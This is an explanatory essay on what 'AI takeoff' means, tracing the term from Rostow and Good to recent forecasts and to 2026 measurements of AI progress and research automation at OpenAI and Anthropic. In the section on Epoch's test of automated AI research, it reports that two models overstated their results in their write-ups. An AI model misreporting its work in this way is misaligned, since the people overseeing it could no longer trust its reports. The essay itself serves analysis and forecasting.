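# What "AI takeoff" means, and how economists and forecasters would recognise one

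## What do people mean by an AI "takeoff"?

People use "AI takeoff" to mean either a period in which artificial intelligence advances very fast or one in which it changes the world very fast. In a *capability takeoff*, AI systems rapidly become more capable, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory is using them. In an *economic takeoff*, AI causes a large and lasting increase in the growth rate of economic output. AI researchers tend to mean the first and economists the second, which is one reason they so often misunderstand each other.

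A capability takeoff can happen without an economic one. Suppose a company builds an AI system that can do the work of its own research staff, and keeps it in-house. The system designs a better successor, that one designs another, and within a year the company has a system far more capable than any human scientist. Because the company has sold none of this technology, hospitals, farms and banks run as they did the year before, and the national accounts show the same 2% growth they would have shown anyway. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss this kind of case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American research organisation RAND. They note that it particularly worries some people, because outsiders would see little of the progress until the company released it. The economy could also change a great deal without any leap in what AI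 systems can do, if the systems improved in modest steps and firms adopted each improvement quickly.

### Where the word comes from

Economists used the term "take-off" before it was applied to AI. The economic historian Walt Rostow used it in a book that *Historical growth modelling*, a chapter on theories of growth, dates to 1952. Four years later, in *The take-off into self-sustained growth*, Rostow (1956) described it more fully as a short, decisive period in a country's history after which growth sustains itself. He held that during take-off, a country's investment rises from about 5% of national income or less to 10% or more. At 5%, population growth absorbs most of the gain, while at 10%, income per head can keep rising. He used this rule to date take-off to 1783 to 1802 in Britain, 1843 to 1860 in the United States, and 1878 to 1900 in Japan.

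Simon Kuznets, the leading authority on national income statistics, looked for the jump in investment and mostly did not find it. In the long series he assembled, England and Wales invested about 4% of output in 1700–1740 and 6.5% in 1770–1800, and the United Kingdom did not reach 10% until the 1860s. The rise took about a century, not the two decades Rostow had proposed. Sweden reached 10% some seventy years after its supposed take-off began, while Argentina had been well above 10% for most of the three decades before its own. Canada fit the pattern, but the US figures began only in 1869, too late to test Rostow's claim there. Kuznets called the evidence inconclusive.

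Kuznets (1963), in *Notes on the Take-Off*, also complained that Rostow had never spelled out what separates modern growth from earlier growth. A rising investment share was one of many features of modern growth on Kuznets's own list, which also included sustained growth in output per head and the movement of people into industry and cities.

Rostow believed that he had won the debate. In *Coda* (2012), his reflections on it as of 1990, he pointed to a 1971 book in which Kuznets accepted that the shift to modern growth was a datable break, and gave dates for eight countries. Rostow found them quite consistent with his own. This is Rostow's own account, and agreement about the dates does not make the investment rate a good marker of takeoff, since Britain's rate rose slowly on any reading of the figures. Two economists could roughly agree on when growth had changed and still disagree, a century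 or more later, about which statistic showed it.

It is unclear whether AI writers took the word from Rostow, but the idea they applied it to came from the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on early learning machines, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is good enough, people can have it design a better one, and that an "explosion" will then follow. He added that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and that people would no longer need to work, so the two senses of takeoff were mixed from the start.

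The better-known version is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which many writers date to 1965. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

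Good gave a reason to expect this loop of redesign, but he did not show that the returns are high enough for an explosion. Suppose the first redesign improves the machine by one unit, and each later redesign brings *r* times the gain of the one before. If *r* is 0.5, the gains run 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and never add up to more than 2. If *r* is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and the total grows until physics or a shortage of chips stops it. Much of the later debate about capability takeoff is about the value of *r*.

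By 2004 people were using "hard takeoff" for the abrupt version of Good's story when discussing the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which technological change outruns human understanding. In a comment under the blog post *We need a better word than "Singularity"*, Brian Atkins imagined someone looking back on "the period of 75.8 hours in 2018 when things changed". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularised the word "singularity", distinguished soft from hard takeoffs in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005). A soft takeoff takes years, and people may dispute exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors. Vinge compared a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and doubted that anyone could plan for it. By March 2008 the same blog had published *Better word than "singularity"*,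 which proposed replacing the older word with "the takeoff", partly because people in the field already talked of hard and soft takeoffs.

None of these definitions mentions economic output or growth. A hard takeoff in Vinge's sense is a fast capability takeoff, and it might end before statisticians had collected one quarter's data.

### Three stages and two disputes

Gopal Sarma, the lead author of the RAND review, argued in an earlier paper, *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017), that takeoff speed is the rate at which the systems' own intelligence changes, not the rate at which people see the world change around them. He thought the word "explosion" had misled people into picturing sudden upheaval everywhere. He also argued that a hard takeoff would disrupt society less than a soft one, because more intelligent systems would act with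 more insight and precision. He acknowledged that this follows only if the designers have given the systems the right values beforehand, which is a very large condition.

The 2026 review has a more useful way of keeping things apart (language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed and checked them). Sarma and colleagues divide the route from laboratory to society into three stages:

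- *Capability existence*: a system with the ability in question exists somewhere, probably inside the company that developed it.
- *Operational deployment*: widely used products and ways of working include that ability, though society at large has not yet felt much.
- *Societal transformation onset*: AI begins to have measurable effects, on a significant scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

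A capability takeoff can happen entirely within the first stage. An economic takeoff happens well into the third stage, because AI could raise productivity enough for economists to notice without growth taking off.

Much of the disagreement about dates disappears once the stages are separated. One person might predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, by 2030. Another might predict no major effect on jobs until 2045. Sarma and colleagues point out that both may be right. They argue that safety and security measures should respond to the first stage, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have it, whereas labour and education policy can follow the economic effects.

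The gaps between stages could be long or short. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a very capable system might help deploy itself. The comparison is loose, because signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around a new source of power.

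The review then separates two disputes that people tend to merge under the word "takeoff". One is about how quickly capabilities will improve once AI reaches human level at key cognitive tasks. Some people expect continuous progress over years, with each advance in use before the next arrives. Others expect AI to automate AI research and make years of progress in months or weeks. A third group thinks that hardware, data or diminishing returns will slow progress, so that a decade or more might pass between AI that can fully automate research and superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains.

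The other dispute is about diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability to general use. People disagree about how quickly an existing capability will change the economy. Those who expect fast change think that competition will create strong pressure to adopt AI, and that AI will remove the obstacles to its own use. Those who expect slow change point to regulation, liability, the reorganisation of firms and the need for physical equipment. A person's view on one dispute does not determine their view on the other. For example, Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics" who may well accept that AGI is near but still expect the economic transformation in the 2040s or later.

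People mainly disagree about how closely AI's economic effects will track its capabilities. Those who expect gradual improvement generally think the two will grow together, because each new system goes to market. Those who expect rapid improvement think capabilities in the laboratory could advance much faster than their effects outside it. Definitions of takeoff differ in the same way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano measures it by how fast world output doubles.

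### When, how long and how smoothly

People also conflate three questions about either kind of takeoff: when it starts, how long it lasts, and whether progress is continuous or jumps.

Confusion between the first two has grown as AGI has come to seem closer. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra recalls that ten years ago people argued over whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Now even many who see little danger in AI expect something they call AGI within a decade. Cotra suspects they remain calm because they expect the real world to take a very long time to change after that.

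She shows this by holding the starting date fixed. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will then make in each calendar year. On a "fast" view, little happens in physical technology at first, while AI improves itself, and then centuries' worth of inventions arrive within months or even days. On a "slow" view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production, but the world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Sceptics expect AI to speed research up modestly, or merely to keep it from slowing down.

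The length of a takeoff also depends on where the clock starts, so a takeoff speed is meaningful only if the speaker names both the starting and ending milestones. Suppose AI becomes a competent office worker in 2027, masters all scientific work in 2033 and reaches superintelligence in 2035. Someone who calls the office worker AGI will report an eight-year takeoff, while someone who reserves the term for the AI that masters science will report a two-year one. Cotra argues that people with the very shortest timelines often have a mild version of AGI in mind, and so overstate how long the takeoff from it will be.

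A discontinuity in AI progress is a jump well above the level that the earlier trend would have predicted. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every year. If the doubling time shrinks to six months, then three, then one, the takeoff is extremely fast but continuous. If instead one new system reaches the level that the old trend would have taken ten more years to reach, and progress then returns to its earlier pace, the discontinuity is large, but superintelligence may still be decades away.

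The common labels are misleading. Many people use "slow takeoff" for a continuous one, in which AI has large effects early and the acceleration begins sooner, so the world may reach the end point earlier than under a "fast" takeoff. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a forum post, proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, or a return to "soft" and "hard". A forecast of AGI within a few years is compatible with a smooth path, as Sarma and colleagues note of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario with a very early date.

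### The arithmetic of growth

For an economic takeoff the basic quantity is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted here for inflation. Gross world product is the same thing for the whole world. If output grows at a rate *g* each year, then after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times its starting value. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

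doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

At 30% growth, *g* is 0.30, ln 2 is 0.693 and ln 1.30 is 0.262, so output doubles in 2.64 years.

| Growth per year | ln(1 + *g*) | Doubling time | Output after ten years, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0198 | 35.0 years | 1.22 |
| 15% | 0.1398 | 4.96 years | 4.05 |
| 30% | 0.2624 | 2.64 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 0.6931 | 1 year | 1,024 |

The first row is roughly the pace of the richest economies. Some of the people in Cotra's essay think AGI might add half a percentage point to it, which would shorten the doubling time from 35 years to 28. That would be welcome, but still far from the growth in the third row. The formula can also convert a doubling time into a growth rate. An economy that doubles in four years is growing by 2^(1/4) − 1, or 18.9%, a year. The doubling time falls in a takeoff, whereas it stays constant under steady growth,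 however fast that growth is.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain, so better technology should raise it. The capital share is the fraction of income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. The economist William Nordhaus uses it in his tests for an approaching "economic singularity".

The distinction that causes the most trouble is between a higher *level* of output and a higher *growth rate*. Without AI, an economy that starts with an output of 100 and grows by 2% a year reaches 181 after thirty years. If AI makes the whole economy 10% more productive over five years and then has no further effect, growth runs at about 4% for those five years before returning to 2%, and output reaches 199 after thirty years. If AI instead raises growth from 2% to 3% permanently, the gain is smaller at first, but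 it overtakes the one-off gain within ten years and brings output to 243 after thirty.

Economists have confused the two before when considering Rostow's own indicator, the share of income a country saves and invests. The historian of economics Mauro Boianovsky quotes Robert Solow, the founder of modern growth theory, on an older growth model that led many people to a "mechanical belief" that doubling this share would double a country's long-run growth rate. In Solow's own theory, the extra investment makes the country richer and temporarily speeds up growth, but doesn't change the long-run rate.

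With AI, the one-off gain could be very large. If it doubled output over ten years, on top of the usual 2% growth, the economy would grow by an average of 9.3% a year for a decade and then return to 2%. In the fifth year, an economist could not tell from the growth figures alone whether this was a lasting economic takeoff or a one-off gain that was half complete.

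## How is takeoff defined and measured by what AI systems can do?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorts capability takeoffs by how long AI takes to get from human level to superintelligence. He calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The bands reflect what people could do in the time available. In a few days they could only use plans they had already made, while over several decades governments could run trials, argue about the results and pass laws.

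Bostrom's definition leaves out the period before AI reaches human level. In a 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argued that the bigger disagreement is about this period, when AI already has a huge effect. He therefore measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020.

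"Readily" here means that organisations would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. It also means that there is enough computing power to run as many copies as it would take to replace the people now doing the work. This is still a definition of capability takeoff, even though it uses economic weights, because it doesn't require anyone to have actually been replaced.

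World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers, so AI that could do 20% of their work could add about $10 trillion a year. Davidson admits that the 20% threshold is fairly arbitrary, but a single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. He also considered measuring takeoff by how long economic growth takes to rise from 5% a year to 30%, but noted that AI capabilities might increase very rapidly while bottlenecks held GDP back.

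### How long would it take?

Davidson treated takeoff as a distance, measured in "effective compute", that AI covers at a certain speed. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the training algorithms, so halving the computing power needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the number of chips. His best guess was that AGI, here meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can do 20% of them. He thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

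To estimate the speed, he first assumed that AI gives no help. The effective compute in the largest training run would then grow about threefold a year, and crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about eight years. A more careful model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened this to about twelve years. Letting AI take over part of the research and part of the wider economy cut it to about five. Finally, he ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the median was about three years.

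| Chance that takeoff is at least this short | The model's result | Davidson's own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20% | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50% | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80% | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90% | 12.5 years | 20 years |

His own range is wider because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden leap, as well as delays in training AI and putting it to use. He expected the further step from AGI to superintelligence, which is what Bostrom defines as takeoff, to take less than a year. That would most likely be a moderate takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

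The model's central assumption is that AI improves smoothly as effective compute grows. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that this mostly assumes away a concern of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who think someone might discover a new kind of AI that works so much better than current methods that calculations about training compute would no longer matter. Their favourite comparison is the step from chimpanzees to humans, a seemingly small biological change that had enormous results. The reviewer also varied the model's settings and found it hard to avoid an explosion. Avoiding one meant assuming severe bottlenecks, or that extra researchers add very little, to a degree that did not seem to match real economies. This is some reassurance about the model's dozens of parameters, but it doesn't test the assumption of smooth improvement, because every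 run shares it.

The model's dates now look too late. It put AGI at 2043 and a surge of investment at around 2034, and the reviewer already thought the second date far too late in 2023. An earlier AGI date should also mean a shorter takeoff. In the model, if AGI is easier to build, the gap is smaller and companies can cross it faster, because they can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips they use for one training run. By Davidson's logic, someone who now expects AGI around 2030 should probably expect a takeoff shorter than the three-year median, unless companies have already used up most of the room to spend more.

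In 2025 Davidson returned to the question with Tom Houlden in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*. This time they estimated how much progress better software alone would bring once AI had fully automated AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

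The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, divides the route into smaller steps. Its model of December 2025 has five milestones:

- *Automated coder*: AI that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff.
- *Superhuman AI researcher*: AI that could do all of the company's AI research, leaving human researchers with nothing to add.
- *Superintelligent AI researcher*: AI that beats the company's best human researcher by twice the margin by which that person beats the median one.
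- *Top-expert-dominating AI*: AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- *Artificial superintelligence*: AI that beats the best humans by twice the margin by which they beat the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The coding and research milestones concern only AI development, so a company could pass them with systems that were still mediocre at law or medicine. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence took about a year. The group estimated how long human researchers would need for each step, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. The December model put the automation of coding about three years later than the group's earlier model did, mainly because the group assumed AI would help less before that point. How long takeoff then lasts depends largely on whether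 AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than good ideas get harder to find.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, simplified this model to eight parameters in February 2026. In his version, listed in METR's *Notes*, AI automates 99% of AI research in about 2032.

The one-year takeoff in *AI 2027* and Davidson's three-year takeoff are not directly comparable, because they start from different milestones. *AI 2027* starts from an automated coder, which may arrive before or after Davidson's starting point, when AI can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work. Davidson's model gives a longer takeoff, with a median of 4.3 years, when it counts only software and hardware research tasks. AI may automate this research more easily than other work, in which case that takeoff would start much earlier.

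### How big is a jump?

A takeoff can be short without any discontinuity, so discontinuity needs a separate measure. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden progress in past technologies, counts how many years of earlier progress arrive in one step. It fits a line to the earlier record, finds the date when that line would have reached the new level, and subtracts the date when the level was actually reached.

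Suppose a score has risen by 10 points a year and is on track to reach 120 in January 2026, but a new system scores 150 that month. At the old rate, the score would have reached 150 in January 2029, so the jump equals three years of progress. If a quantity doubles every year instead, a jump to eight times the expected level also equals three years of progress, because it takes three doublings to grow eightfold.

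AI Impacts treated a jump of ten years' progress as substantial and one of a hundred years' progress as large. Large jumps are rare, but it found ten in a few dozen historical trends, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph.

The number of years of progress an advance represents depends heavily on the earlier trend it is compared with. A modest advance represents many years if progress had almost stopped beforehand, while even a startling one represents only a few months if progress was already very fast. The number also depends on the date chosen as the start of the earlier trend. Both problems arise in the measurements from 2026.

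### What the benchmarks show

Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. A single benchmark is useful for only a year or two, because models soon go from failing most of the problems to solving most of them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines dozens of benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch fits a statistical model to all the results to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI system's ability, which is roughly how an exam board compares pupils who sat different papers. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch defines GPT-5's score as 150.

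According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 144.6 in March 2025, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 158.6 in March 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, a gain of 14 points in just under a year. In September 2026 Epoch also put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on its release on 9 November. At the usual rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6 to about 168 by that day, so the new model was about six points, or five months, ahead of that trend.

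A five-month jump is small, and it may partly reflect uncertainty in the scores. Epoch's range for a single model, GPT-5.3 Codex, runs from 153.7 to 159.7, as wide as the whole lead. One new record is also not enough to tell whether the slope has changed or the line has only shifted upwards.

The evidence for an earlier acceleration, in 2024, is better. Epoch checked four measures of capability and found a speed-up in three of them. The best fit was a one-off jump plus a trend two to three times as steep for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody can attribute the whole speed-up to one cause, because several things changed within the same few months, including much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes.

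The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, rose in a straight line throughout. In that test, models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies have not been training models for these conditions. If so, part of the acceleration may be limited to skills that companies train for, in which case the other three measures would overstate how fast AI in general is improving.

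A deeper problem with saying that progress on an index has "doubled" is that the step from 140 to 150 is not obviously equal to the step from 150 to 160, just as one interval of IQ is not obviously equal to the next. The statistical model sets the size of the steps, and a different but equally reasonable model could stretch or squeeze them. Only the order in which AI models rank stays the same whatever the scale.

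METR's best-known measure uses a more natural unit, the time a human programmer would need for a task that the AI can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure was double the record set two months earlier, but METR's range for it was 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, and nobody can tell where its limit is without problems that it fails. An apparent leap like this could come from the model or from the shortage of hard problems.

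These tasks are also tidier than real work. METR found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests of one popular coding benchmark. Naam makes a broader case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He reports that the length of real tasks OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trends would predict. Four months is a short period, and real tasks vary more than test problems, but this is still a reason to doubt that a doubling on a benchmark means a doubling in useful work.

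### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A dramatic chart from 2026 tracks AI progress by pretraining loss rather than by a test of skill. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. The loss measures how badly the finished model predicts text it has not seen. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code.

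The loss here is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a 2026 model that began solving notable open problems in mathematics about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of e^−0.99, or 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. The change looks small, and nobody predicted which abilities would come with it.

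In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

The AI Impacts method converts this into years of progress at the old rate. By November 2026, nine months after the break, the loss had fallen by about 0.117 on the new line, compared with 0.017 on the old one. The extra 0.1 would have taken between four and five years at the old rate. Several models contributed to the fall, so it is a steeper slope rather than a single jump.

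The old rate was also suspiciously low. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in those years came from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for what happened next. On this account, OpenAI had failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and caught up.

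The average pace supports this explanation. From GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in a little over three years, or between 0.04 and 0.05 a year. That average, which covers the stall and the recovery, is about twice the old rate and far below seven times it. OpenAI attributes the break mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power and less to automation, although AI has made real contributions to the design of its latest models. Catching up would explain a burst of progress, but it would not by itself keep the loss falling this steeply through 2027. If the loss is still falling by 0.15 a year at the end of 2027, this explanation will look much weaker.

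Loss also fails to reflect some large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. At 14 points a year, the 22-point difference equals more than a year and a half of progress.

The loss has broken its trend in 2026, but the capability indices have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this on 5 December. They suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better need not score better by the same amount once every model can think at length. For now, the sevenfold figure is good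 evidence about pretraining at one company, but weak evidence about how fast AI as a whole is improving.

Comparing companies would help, but this is difficult because they use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Anthropic has now published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, welcomes the measure as a research tool but warns that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

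### How much AI research does AI do?

To speed up its own development, AI has to take over research work, and this can be measured more directly. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The growth is remarkable, but the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the company works. If Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly while everyone else worked at the old pace, the company would have finished the same work in 74% of the time, about 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since the work Claude leads still takes time and supervision.

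Sarma and colleagues suggest that if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research, people who expect a long wait for AGI should revise their assumptions. Anthropic's figure was about halfway to that threshold in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended the company's curve and projected that Claude would be leading the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This is five years sooner than in Kwa's simplified model. But the curve starts near zero and covers six months, so it can support many extrapolations, and the last tasks to be automated are often the hardest.

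Counts of code give much larger numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. By the third quarter, according to the company's October securities filing, the figure was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to the eightfold figure, assuming that each line of code was as good as before. Every model implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

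Researchers' own impressions are just as hard to use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Even if staff do some tasks 12 times as fast, they may spend the time saved waiting for experiments to finish.

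Anthropic regularly tests the research ability of new models by asking them to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 the unreleased Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast, Tom's Hardware reports. But METR (2026) warned in July that agents may do well on textbook problems without being able to improve the highly tuned algorithms that leading companies use.

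Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent such methods.

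One method is a small sample, and models are changing quickly, but the result is consistent with the others. Speeding up existing code has a clear target and instant feedback, whereas inventing a method requires deciding what is worth trying. An AI that is excellent at the first and poor at the second would produce what Anthropic has seen: far more code, delighted engineers and a much smaller increase in the pace of progress.

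### What a company can see before anyone else

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best estimate of that pace. Researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 of its staff and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

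The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

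*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks the drop could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

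In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist makes a more specific objection. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. In that case, progress in the industry's best models has sped up only once, and there is no need to credit AI systems doing research. METR's own view of late 2025 allows for this explanation. But it accounts less well for why Anthropic is still improving at the faster rate a year later, when it has already overtaken OpenAI, the company it was supposedly catching up with.

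The same data could also show a jump. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored about 5.8 points above a line that had been rising by 13.6 points a year. By the AI Impacts method, it was about five months early. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a similar figure in its title and suggests that the jump may be temporary. Mythos appears to be in a larger class of model than its predecessors, so its lead may come from extra computing power. Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model, was back within about a point of the old line.

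Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and their scores keep climbing faster than the old trend. This is evidence against a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, which would be a defensible reading of the public models alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. The most sensible reading of the data so far seems to be a jump of a few months' progress plus a real acceleration of between 1.4 and 2 times. The jump is far smaller than the ten years that AI Impacts counts as substantial. If the acceleration goes no further, a decade of progress would take five to seven years, which is very fast but is not what Bostrom or Davidson meant by a fast takeoff.

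Only people with access to the unreleased models could have told these readings apart, so a company's internal figures matter a great deal. If a company keeps each model to itself for six months, outsiders miss half a year of progress at the old pace. At twice that pace they miss what used to take a year, and at ten times they miss what used to take five years, so the public record is least informative when progress is fastest. Sarma and colleagues regard the automation of AI research as the most relevant early sign of a rapid gain in capability, and think that outsiders who infer it from indirect clues will be far less reliable than the companies themselves.

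A company's own statements can also go out of date within weeks. Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company said in August it did not believe it had reached this threshold. METR's estimate for October was almost exactly two years of progress in one.

But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had reasons to seem both fast and safe. For now, outsiders who want to know whether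 AI is speeding up its own development have to rely on METR's judgement of data they cannot see.

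## How fast must the economy grow to count as a takeoff?

Governments publish their growth figures, so outsiders can look for an economic takeoff without seeing inside an AI company. They still have to agree on how much growth would count. World output now grows by about 3% a year, and the highest annual growth in about six decades was 6.6%, according to *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay on the forecasting site Metaculus. Most proposed thresholds for a takeoff lie between 15% and 100%.

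### Christiano's test

Under the best-known test, from Christiano (2018), a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. It is fast if output doubles within a single year without an earlier four-year doubling. He expected the same pattern at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

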